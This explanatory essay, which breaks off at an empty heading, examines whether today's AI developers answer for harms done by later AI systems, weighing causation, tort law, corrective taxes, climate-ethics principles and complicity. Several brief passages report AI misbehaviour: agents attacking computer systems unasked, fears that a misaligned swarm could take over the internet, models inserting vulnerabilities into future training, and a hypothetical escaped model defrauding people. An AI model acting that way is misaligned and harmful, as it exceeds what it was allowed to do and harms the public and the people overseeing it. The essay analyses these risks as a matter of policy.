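# Responsibility of Today's AI Developers for the Harms of Later AI Systems

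## What it means to be responsible for a later system's harms

The responsibility of today's AI developers for the harms of later AI systems involves ethics, law and public finance. Frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at a given time, build on their predecessors, so a company that sells a harmless model today may still make it more likely that a stronger model, perhaps another company's, does serious damage some years from now. People disagree about whether the first company is responsible for that added risk. Those who think it is disagree about whether it deserves blame, owes damages or simply should set money aside.

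Suppose Company A releases a model this year that harms nobody. Three years later, Company B releases a much stronger system that causes a disaster. B's engineers drew on methods that A had developed, and B's managers rushed the release because A was winning their customers. Here, A is the present developer and B is the later actor, a term that also covers anyone who deploys or misuses B's system.

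### Four questions about Company A

Asking whether A "is responsible" could mean asking whether A should take precautions, whether A is to blame if things go wrong, or whether A should pay. Survey answers can be similarly ambiguous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, whose median ratings put developers of general-purpose models at "highly" to "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. The experts' comments on the welfare of AI systems revealed that some had in mind harm to the systems and others harm to humans. A high responsibility rating for developers is also open to different readings, since it could refer to precaution, blame, or payment.

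Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish the senses of "responsibility" using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, and concerns what should be done from now on. Legal liability and moral responsibility mostly concern what has already happened. Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, makes a finer division into six senses, but the questions that matter most for A are whether it helped cause the disaster, whether it is to blame, whether it is legally liable, and whether it should pay.

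Porter and colleagues count an actor as having caused an outcome if it was a cause, even if it was not the main one. They suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In B's disaster, that set was A's methods, B's computers and money, B's decision to hurry, and whatever finally set the system off. Without A's methods, the other conditions would not have been sufficient, so A is a cause. This holds even if a Company C was ready to publish identical methods a month later, because C's work played no part in what happened. A simpler test, which asks whether the disaster would have occurred without A, would not count A as a cause in that case.

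If the bar for responsibility is low, many others also meet it, including the university that trained A's engineers and the firm that made the chips. The test needs a further condition to distinguish A from them.

Porter and colleagues add that an actor is blameworthy only if it could have chosen otherwise, was in a position to foresee the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other. A's managers chose freely to release their model, so the first condition is rarely in doubt, except where B took A's methods without permission. Foresight is harder to establish, because A could well have expected rivals to copy it without expecting B or this disaster. Foresight alone would also not make A blameworthy. Winning customers with a good product breaches no ordinary standard of care, though publishing a method that A had reason to think dangerous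 might.

A person can be legally liable without being blameworthy. In negligence, the main route to damages in common-law countries, a claimant must show that A owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A defendant who could not have met the standard of a reasonable person is still liable. Courts apply strict liability to unusually hazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The blaster must pay for the injuries he causes however careful he was (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, 2003). Liability can even reach someone who contributed nothing to the harm. *What's my role?* (2024) gives vicarious responsibility as the exception to the usual link between responsibility and causation; the standard case is an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs. But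 damages require a harm that has already happened, so nobody has a claim during the three years between A's release and B's disaster.

Courts have dealt with chains of actors for a long time. *Toward A Unified Theory of Torts* (Calabresi, 2007) retells the 1773 English case of Scott v. Shepherd. Someone threw a lighted firework, two people in turn tossed it away from themselves, and it exploded and injured the plaintiff, who sued the first thrower. The old action for injuries covered only direct ones, and Calabresi remarks that without this limit everyone would be liable for everything. Some of the judges stretched the categories to let the plaintiff recover, but Blackstone refused. The comparison with A is limited because the people in the middle acted in an instant to protect themselves, while B had three years to think.

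The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users all play a part in them. That difficulty exists even for a single product. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes European Union rules as tracing an action from a model's provider to its deployer and overseer, but not back to the many contributors who shaped the model, of whom A seems to be one.

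A person can have a duty to pay without being to blame. Damages, unlike a prison sentence, can be borne by someone else, such as an insurer. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman (2005) recalls arguing in his early work that a victim's claim to repair and an injurer's duty to compensate rest on separate grounds. On that view, victims could draw on a common fund, and the state could charge everyone who took unjustifiable risks, whether or not those risks led to harm. Coleman later came to regret the separation. He now holds that the victim of a wrong has a complaint against a particular person, and that a scheme that treats the loss as a cost to be assigned to someone overlooks that complaint. Calabresi replies that the core of tort law is a price the state sets on harmful activities, so that people may carry them on if they pay.

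If damages are a price, the state could charge A for its share of the risk without finding that A wronged anyone, but if they repair a wrong, a court has to establish how A wronged B's victims. A tax avoids this problem because it does not accuse A of anything. For the same reason, paying the tax would not answer the complaint of a victim who thinks A behaved badly.

### How present work reaches a later system

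A's work can reach B's system by several routes, and A has more control over some than others. Describing how each route works is easier than determining how much risk it adds, which has to be measured.

The most familiar route is copying. Building a frontier model involves many failed experiments, and when A publishes a method that works, B can skip them. B can also learn from A's work without a publication, because engineers change employers and a product on sale at least proves that such a product can be built. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the chance to free-ride on the leader's research among the advantages of entering a market late.

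A may also hand over the model itself by releasing its weights, the numbers set in training that contain what the model has learned. B can then download the weights and train the model further. Others can train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, and A cannot recall the copies. Without the weights, B can still use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers A's model gives to a very large number of questions. This transfers part of the ability for much less than it cost A to develop. A decides whether to release weights, but distillation may happen without its knowledge and against its terms of service.

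As a research tool, A's model can also write code for experiments, run them, check the results and produce training examples. This helps A build its next model faster and, if A sells the model as a service, helps B do the same, even if B's system has an entirely different design.

Competitive pressure can affect later systems without any transfer of technology. Askell and colleagues describe several companies developing similar systems, each of which would rather finish first than second, and second than third. If one moves faster by spending less on safety and testing, its expected place improves, everyone else's worsens, and the others have a reason to cut too. If they all do, they end up in roughly their original order with riskier systems, which each of them likes less than if nobody had cut. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues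 grant may not hold. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed as well, have not raced to the bottom in the same way. Their best explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make safety failures expensive for established industries. The argument also seems to imply that A can put pressure on B without cutting anything itself, because B has more to lose from delay if A is quick, even if A is careful.

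Finally, commercial success attracts investment. When A's product sells, investors conclude that frontier AI can be profitable, and they fund A, B and new companies. Chip makers and power suppliers expand to meet the demand, and larger training runs become affordable sooner than they otherwise would. A has the least control over this route, short of failing in the market.

A can also reduce later harms through the same routes. B can copy A's safety techniques as readily as its training methods, and investors can fund safety work. The risk that A adds is therefore net of these benefits, and for some developers it could be negative.

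### Putting a price on harm to outsiders

Economists call a cost of this sort an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is missing from its price. The classic harmful example is factory smoke, which the economist Arthur Pigou used in 1920 to argue for taxes on such activities. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, equals the external cost, so whoever decides on the activity has to take that cost into account.

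Suppose A expects to earn $6 million from releasing a model, and the release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost outsiders $100 billion. The expected external cost is $100 billion divided by 10,000, or $10 million. Leaving aside what customers gain, the release loses society $4 million on average, but A goes ahead because it pays none of the $10 million. With a tax equal to the expected external cost, A would lose $4 million by releasing the model as it is. If $1 million of extra precautions would cut the added chance to 1 in 50,000, the expected external cost and the tax would both fall to $2 million, and A could release the safer version and keep $3 million.

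The good result depends on the tax falling when the risk falls. A flat charge of $10 million would have stopped the release without giving A any reason to buy the precautions. The tax in the example also covers only the risk that A adds, which is much less than all the harm B eventually does.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list catastrophic risk as a possible AI externality because companies collect the gains of frontier development while the danger is spread over society and future generations. They add that the probability and size of the harm are speculative, which makes it hard to set a tax rate that is supposed to equal the probability multiplied by the size. The revenue also doesn't automatically reach those who suffer. A corrective tax can change a developer's conduct even if the government spends the proceeds on roads. A levy, meaning a charge whose revenue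 has a stated purpose, is the natural tool when the aim is to have money ready for later costs.

### Who should carry a cost that has not yet arisen

Writers on climate change have debated who should bear its costs, and three of their principles also apply to harms from later AI systems. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* (Mittiga 2019) summarizes all three, and *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, a chapter in the Oxford Handbook of Distributive Justice, also uses them. Under contributor pays, called polluter pays in environmental policy, those who helped cause the problem pay in proportion to their contribution. Under beneficiary pays, those who gained from the harmful activity pay in proportion to their gains, which could include A's shareholders and perhaps its customers. Under ability to pay, the wealthy pay in proportion to their wealth, whether or not they were involved.

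A fourth principle, from accident law and Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), places the cost of a harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, so that they have a reason to do so. The book made the phrase "cheapest cost avoider" famous. That party might be B, if finishing its tests would have been enough, or A, if keeping one set of weights private would have been. It might also be neither, because, as Coleman points out, nothing guarantees that the injurer or the victim in a given lawsuit is the party best placed to prevent such accidents.

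Of the four, only contributor pays depends directly on whether A helped cause the disaster. None of them determines how much protection to provide. *Distributive Justice and Climate Change* treats that as a separate question of justice, between those who would suffer the harm and those who would bear the burden of the precautions.

Any of these is harder to apply to B's disaster in advance than to pollution already in the air. Somebody can estimate past emissions and divide them up, but the disaster may never happen, so charging A today means charging for risk. Coleman sees a case for charging all risk-takers alike instead of only the unlucky ones, but he notes that this could be expensive, since a city might need a police officer at every junction to fine every careless driver. Measuring the carelessness of an AI release is surely harder than spotting bad driving. Still, the difference from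 climate is one of degree, because on Mittiga's account a proper carbon price already includes a premium for harm that emissions may do later.

Nobody knows who a later system's victims will be, and some may not have been born yet. They cannot sue, bargain or take their business elsewhere, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing harms to such people. Mittiga observes that claims for corrective justice usually need an identifiable victim as well as a wrongdoer, which is already a problem for claims about climate change.

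Whoever should pay may also be gone by the time the harm occurs. Many historical polluters are dead, and charging their descendants conflicts with the idea that the polluter should pay. Companies can outlive people, but AI companies also fail, merge and sell their assets, and Askell and colleagues warn that some harms could be too large for any company or insurer to cover. Charging A in the year of its release would collect the money while A still has it, but nobody could check whether the rate was right. Waiting for the disaster would give better evidence of who contributed what, but by then A may no longer exist.

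## The case that developers answer for risks they foreseeably raise

Company A might owe something for the risk it adds before anyone knows whether B's disaster will happen. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A's work raises the chance of grave harm to other people.
2. A can foresee this.
3. A gains from the work.
4. The people exposed to the risk did not consent to it.
5. So A owes them something.

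Much of this argument comes from climate ethics. Henry Shue argued in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) that when a party gains an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, they may demand that it carry extra burdens at least as large as that advantage. Shue was writing about industrialized countries. His principle covers contribution, gain and consent but leaves out foresight, which he thought was unnecessary for a duty to pay.

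The conclusion also needs a general rule that anyone who exposes others to a foreseeable danger for their own benefit owes them something. People who drive to work expose strangers to such a danger. Most people think they may drive, but that they owe pedestrians care and should carry insurance. So the rule is plausible if it can require precautions or payment rather than stopping the activity.

The weakest claim is that A raises the risk. This claim is about A's net effect, so it is false for any developer whose safety work prevents more harm than its products add. Critics also object that B freely chose to rush, or that rivals would have done A's work anyway.

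A's gain is easier to establish, even if A loses money for years, because its founders and investors profit when its shares rise. Gain matters mostly for deciding who should pay for the harm. A charity that gave away the same dangerous method would have just as much reason to be careful, but it seems fairer to charge a company that kept the profits. Simon Caney gives gain a similar role in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), where he finds it less harsh to charge people for harm they caused unknowingly if they also profited from it.

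As for consent, A's customers accepted its terms of service, but B's victims may never have used either company's product. Voters arguably consent through governments that allow the work. However, no government can consent for foreigners or for people not yet born.

The premises also imply that only some of those who contributed to B's disaster owe something for it. The university that trained A's engineers had little reason to foresee the disaster. But a chip maker that sells to frontier developers has seen the same warnings they have and earns a great deal from the trade, so the argument applies to it as well as to A.

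### What developers have foreseen

Frontier developers have themselves supplied much of the evidence that they foresee these risks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in January 2026 that superhuman AI could do civilization-level damage without quick intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also described a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, hurting nobody and causing minimal economic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was treating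 the incident as a near miss, in which limited harm shows that much greater harm could have happened.

The second premise requires A to foresee that its own work adds to the danger of AI, not just to believe that AI is dangerous. Amodei comes close to granting this when he writes that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks more acute. Anthropic came closer still in its October 2026 share prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, and that misaligned behavior could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". A present model could thus affect a later system, though in this case both belong to the same company.

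Anthropic also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. A prospectus is weak evidence of what managers believe, since companies list even remote dangers to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Personal estimates are better evidence. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about the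 successors they help to build. This is close to the position of Company A, whose product is fairly harmless but has a dangerous descendant. But both men were estimating the danger of AI as a whole, so neither figure shows how much one company's work adds to it.

Hubinger was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives expressed more fear in private than to the press. In his view, many people at OpenAI continued because they had not taken the stakes to heart, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody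 else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon thought no private company should take that gamble, and that rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, takes Coxon's complaint to be that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it operates under. Coxon did not call the work fake. Hubinger publicly agreed with him, writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, said that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

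Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors them. Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so that explanation fits him badly, though it could fit executives who still hold shares. If the warnings are exaggerated, the risk is smaller than they suggest and A owes less. But the companies would still find it hard to claim they didn't know about the danger, because they warned the public about it.

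Early carbon emitters can plead ignorance, since a mill owner who burned coal in 1850 had no way of knowing that it would warm the planet. Writers on climate ethics often date the end of this excuse to around 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. Shue thinks the excuse rules out punishing early emitters but not asking them to bear costs, while Caney takes it more seriously as an objection to charging them. A's case doesn't depend on who is right, because the warnings came before the harm. A can also still do something about the risk, whereas the mill owner had no reason to look for precautions.

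A defender of A could answer that A's knowledge is much vaguer than a modern emitter's. Climate scientists can estimate the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can do the equivalent for a model release. On this view, A resembles an emitter in 1900 more than one in 1990. The chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated a few years before 1900 that carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, and few people would blame a factory owner for ignoring him. But Arrhenius expected warming to be pleasant and didn't run the factories, whereas the people now giving odds of 10% or more include the head of a frontier developer. Their uncertainty makes it hard to say how much A owes, but it doesn't mean A was unaware of the risk.

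### Contributing to someone else's wrong

Even if A foresaw B's disaster, A would be less guilty than B. Philosophers use the idea of complicity to work out how much blame someone deserves for contributing to another's wrong.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, even if their own part made no difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many crews took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind. His argument fits A's own staff, who share a project, better than it fits A and B, who are rivals and don't intend to act together.

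Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require less for complicity. Someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit in it, even without joining the wrongdoer or sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. In a summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin's On complicity and compromise* (2017), they add that a person who cooperates fully in the wrong is more than complicit and counts as one of its principal authors. A person whose involvement had no causal effect is less than complicit. *An ethical defense of safer supply* explains Gregory Mellema's related category of facilitating, which means making a harm more likely. Under that definition, a developer whose work raises the risk of a later harm at all facilitates it.

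For the degree of blame, Lepora and Goodin have a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to the wrong the other party commits. Responsibility multiplies both terms, so a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) lists the twelve considerations that go into responsibility, contribution and shared purpose.

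Responsibility depends on whether A acted voluntarily, whether it knew it was contributing, and whether it knew that what it contributed to was wrong. Voluntariness is rarely in doubt, since the threat of losing customers to rivals is much weaker than a threat of violence. A also knows that methods spread to other developers. It is less clear that A knows of any wrong, because B has not committed one yet and A does not know that it will be B. A can only expect that some developer in a race will skimp on testing. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge here, so a developer can't escape responsibility by declining to read its rivals' warnings.

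If B takes every reasonable precaution and the disaster happens anyway, B may have done no wrong for A to be complicit in. Any debt would then depend on the four premises alone, which don't require B to have behaved badly.

Six considerations determine the size of the contribution:

| Consideration | Company A |
|---|---|
| Centrality: how essential the contribution is | High if B needed A's methods to build the system, low if they merely saved B some time |
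| Proximity: how close it is to the wrong in the chain of causes | Low, since three years and many decisions by B come in between |
| Reversibility: whether A can undo it | None for published methods or released weights; some for a model sold as a service, which A can withdraw |
| Temporality: when it comes in relation to the wrong | Well before, so A has time to limit what follows |
| Planning role: whether A helped to plan the wrong | None |
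| Responsiveness: how far A acts on the wrongdoer's wishes | Low, but higher if B is a customer and A adapts its model to B's needs |

Shared purpose depends on how far the two companies' aims overlap, how strongly A holds the common aim, and whether that aim guides what A does. Both companies want powerful, profitable systems, and neither wants a disaster, but B's wrong was to put speed ahead of testing. If A is just as determined to win, and bases its release dates on its rivals' schedules instead of its own test results, it shares some of the purpose behind B's wrong. If A is careful, the overlap is close to zero and the second half of the formula can be ignored.

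A developer's blame can be large even if it contributed little to a disaster. Suppose blame is responsibility times contribution times badness. With invented numbers, a developer with a responsibility of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.01 to a disaster with a badness of 10,000 gets a blame of 50. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a burglar a crowbar, with a responsibility of 1, a contribution of 0.5 and a badness of 10, gets 5. By the same arithmetic, the developer's electricity supplier could also be more to blame than the shopkeeper, which is hard to believe. Perhaps very remote contributions should count as zero, or perhaps blame doesn't multiply in this way. The factors seem more useful for comparing developers, such as one that released its weights and one that didn't, than for measuring how guilty either is.

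Lepora and Goodin also judge a contribution by what the contributor could expect when it acted, so on their view a developer is equally to blame whether or not a later system causes a disaster. This view fits charging developers for risk in advance better than making them pay damages after harm occurs.

### What A might owe besides money

On this account, complicity is blameworthy only *pro tanto*, meaning before other considerations are taken into account. Stanbury and colleagues, writing about doctors in fertility clinics that push unproven extra treatments, say that a complicit person has a case to answer. The doctor might challenge the practice, play a smaller part in it, or at least be open about that part and justify it. Whether the doctor is blameworthy overall depends on this response, which must be more than token. A could respond in several ways.

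Warning others is the least demanding option. A could tell other developers that a method has proved dangerous, report its near misses and publish its estimates of the risk. But people who read a public warning haven't consented to the risk, because they have no way to opt out. The warning may even attract investors, who could take it as a sign that the technology is powerful.

A could also release more slowly, which would give it time to test and take some pressure off B. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part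 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown and an international agreement. If Lifland is right, no developer can do enough by slowing down alone, and A also has a duty to try to get others to slow down with it. Coxon wanted much the same, including agreements between American developers and possibly a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

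Safety research reduces the risk more directly, if B can use the results. A technique that A keeps secret makes A's models safer but not B's. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He has also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises.

Finally, A could support rules, which would bind B, unlike A's own restraint. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models using more than a certain amount of computation and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research and development. These thresholds would exempt small competitors, which weakens the usual suspicion that a company asking for regulation wants to burden them.

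### Lawful, unintended and beneficial

A may reply that everything it did was legal. This has some force as an objection to punishment, since people should be able to know in advance what they will be punished for. It has less force as an objection to a duty to pay, because corrective taxes usually fall on activities that are legal, as burning coal was. The law may also change. In September 2026, American senators were debating whether to make AI companies show that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan. It was unclear what would count as reasonable, and President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules. But the absence of such a law would hardly prove that a company owes nothing when it knows its work is dangerous.

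A may also say that it never meant any harm. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, the lack of a shared purpose reduces A's blame but doesn't remove it. A factory owner can likewise be blamed for smoke they don't intend. Many moral traditions excuse foreseen but unintended harm more readily than intended harm, though usually only if the good achieved is large enough to justify it.

Amodei thinks AI could do enormous good. He expects that it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But even if the benefits of A's work exceed the risks, whether the work should go ahead is a separate question from who should bear its costs. In the earlier example, A expected to earn $6 million from a release that imposed an expected cost of $10 million on outsiders. Suppose that customers would also gain $9 million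 beyond what they pay. The release is now worth $5 million to society, but the outsiders are still $10 million worse off on average. A could raise an extra $5 million through higher prices without losing customers, pay the outsiders their $10 million and keep $1 million. The customers would still be $4 million ahead. The benefits that justify the release therefore also make it possible to compensate the people it puts at risk. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so in that case the money would have to go into prevention.

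Benefits can cancel risks more easily when both fall on the same people. A vaccine with rare side effects can be good for everyone who takes it. If AI cures diseases everywhere, most of the people whom A puts at risk may gain more than they lose, and the case that A wrongs them becomes much weaker. But faster AI development would benefit people unevenly. Someone who is dying now could gain everything from a cure that arrives a year sooner, while a healthy child loses little by waiting and has a whole life at stake. Caney, in *Climate Change, Human Rights and Moral Thresholds* (2010), would object to adding up these gains and losses. He argues that climate change threatens people's rights to life, health and subsistence, and that gains to others can't make up for violating them. A rule that strict would forbid driving if it applied to every small risk, so the strength of this objection depends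 heavily on how large the risk from A's work is.

Setting A's benefits against the risk may also count them twice. When Shue considered a similar argument, that poor countries had shared in the benefits of industrialization, he replied that they had mostly been charged for them. A's customers also pay for its products. A could fairly set against the risk only the benefits it gives away, such as safety methods that B copies for free.

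Besides, A can usually delay a model's release rather than cancel it. If a careful release next year would bring most of the same benefits, only the benefit of having the model a year earlier can offset the added risk of releasing it now. But patients like Amodei's father could die because of the delay.

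## The case that only the later builder or user answers

B's managers could have finished testing their system. They knew it was powerful, and nobody forced them to release it early. On one view, only B, or whoever misused B's system, is therefore responsible for the disaster, and A owes nothing even if it foresaw something like it.

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known legal defense of this view in *Causation in the Law* (1959), which tried to explain how judges decide who caused a harm. Courts usually first ask whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm at all, and A's did. They then ask whether the conduct was a proximate cause, meaning one connected closely enough to the harm to make the defendant legally responsible. Without such a limit, responsibility would extend almost indefinitely. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Causation in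 the Law*, Honoré (2005) gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up and murders someone, but the doctor is not responsible for the murder.

Hart and Honoré thought that people explain a harm by tracing it back to something abnormal or to a deliberate human act, and usually stop there. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause and say that it breaks the chain of causation. The break is a metaphor, because A's methods are still in B's system, but as part of the background, like the oxygen in a room that catches fire. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for the roles of both abnormality and choice. But this evidence is about how people pick out causes, and they could be wrong about who should pay.

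Honoré also has a moral reason for the limit. If everyone who made a result possible shared in it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who helped. People would lose the sense that their achievements and failures are their own. By the same reasoning, if B's free choices relieve A of responsibility for the disaster, A also gets no credit for any disease that B cures with A's methods.

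English criminal law applies the idea strictly. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords considered whether a person who supplies an illegal drug is guilty of manslaughter if the buyer takes it freely and dies. It answered "never" where the buyer is "a fully informed and responsible adult". The buyer's act has to be free, deliberate and informed. In a murder case, *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal recalled an example that tests whether an act is informed, in which someone urges a weak swimmer into the water with a false promise to help if needed. Even the defense lawyer accepted that this person could be liable if the swimmer drowned. A could be in a similar position if it knew that a method made models deceive their testers and published it without mentioning this, because B's choice would be free but not informed.

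### Company A in court

In the current *Causation in the Law* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Michael Moore lists the conditions under which a later person's act breaks the chain of causation in English and American law. B easily meets most of them. It acted after A, its decision mattered, and its managers were responsible adults whom nobody had threatened. But B might fail two others, which require the later person to have acted independently of any motive the defendant supplied and to have been highly culpable.

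B rushed because A was winning its customers, so A arguably supplied the motive, though a court would probably hesitate to accept this argument. If a bakery sells better bread and its rival starts mixing chalk into the flour to save money, few people would blame the better bakery. Still, John Gardner, in his own *Causation in the Law*, suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity. A's published methods gave B an opportunity, while A's commercial success gave it a reason. B's choice is therefore a weaker defense for A when the link is competition than when it is published methods, even though A handed nothing over by competing. A would do better to argue that competing for customers is not a wrong.

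As for culpability, Moore writes that a later person's act usually breaks the causal chain only if they intended the harm, though recklessness is sometimes enough. Negligence isn't, so the chain stays intact if B's managers carelessly believed that their tests were adequate. It may break if they knew of a serious danger and went ahead, and it would almost certainly break if a terrorist used B's system to cause the disaster on purpose. A's legal position thus improves as the later actor's conduct gets worse, although the victims' losses are the same.

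Even if the chain of causation is intact, the victims must prove the rest of their negligence claim, including that the harm fell within the scope of A's duty. If A was careless because its model gave dangerous medical advice, that wouldn't make A liable for a cyberattack by B's system. The cyberattack would be much closer to what A should have guarded against if A had published a method that it knew made models hard to control.

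A must also have raised the probability of the harm. In Honoré's example, someone wrongfully delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane that crashes. The passenger would have lived without the delay, but the delay didn't make a crash more likely. Finally, a contribution can become too remote as the steps between it and the harm multiply, and B made three years of decisions after A's release.

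A would probably win most lawsuits over B's disaster, but often because it had breached no duty or because its connection to the disaster was too remote, not because B had acted freely.

### AI as a platform

Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers should not be liable when customers misuse their models. But he thinks OpenAI could and probably should be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and started defrauding people online.

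Ball starts from the claim that AI is a platform technology, like railroads, electricity, telephones and the internet, and that almost every other activity will come to depend on it. American law gives the providers of such technologies near-total protection from lawsuits over misuse. People defrauded by phone can't sue the phone company. A power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so Ball doesn't see this protection as a favor to business. He thinks the uses of a platform are so varied that statutes and regulators deal with the harms better than lawsuits do. Making providers liable for all misuse would, at the extreme, make them pay for "the negative externalities of civilization itself", which no firm could afford.

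Ball also doubts that foresight can limit what a developer owes. A railroad has a fairly narrow range of foreseeable misuses. But everything people do relies on intelligence, so it is hard to say what a company that builds human-level intelligence could *not* have foreseen. He imagines a world in which humans are still basically apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers full human intelligence. The finder fences off the spring and sells the water. If the finder were liable for everything anyone did with human intelligence, the business would soon fail.

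Ball also has practical objections. Developers can always protect a model better by keeping its weights private, so he expects any liability to be strict in effect for those who release them. Victims would also sue whoever had the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone after a firm deployed it, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm. Judges and juries without expertise would set the industry's first real safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's figures, victims receive about 50% of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the American compensation program for vaccine injuries.

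Ball is writing about a developer's customers, not about rival developers who build something stronger. But if A isn't liable for what its own customers do, it is hard to see why it should be liable for what B's customers do. Ball also criticizes SB 222, a California bill that would let victims of the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires sue fossil fuel companies for their part in climate change. He warns that an enormous range of real harms can be traced back to the makers of fundamental technologies.

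The comparison with electricity is weakest where A can see what its customers are doing. A power company can't tell whether a customer is using its electricity to forge checks, but a developer that runs its model as a service can look for dangerous requests and refuse them. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. A developer that chooses to release its model's weights usually gives up the ability to monitor how they are used.

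The argument also relies heavily on the phrase "in the limit". A could be charged something without being charged for all of civilization. In the earlier example, the expected cost of A's release was $10 million, although the disaster would cost $100 billion. Likewise, the owner of the spring could owe something for selling water to a known murderer without being responsible for every later crime. Ball's practical objections are to courts, and would not apply in the same way to a tax.

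Ball accepts that developers should bear some of the costs. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he thinks it would be unjust to leave the whole burden to the police and taxpayers. He proposes that government license private bodies to set safety standards and audit the developers who choose to join. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. So even Ball doesn't hold only the later user responsible, though he would replace most of the developer's duty to pay with a duty to take precautions.

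### What an advocate of liability concedes

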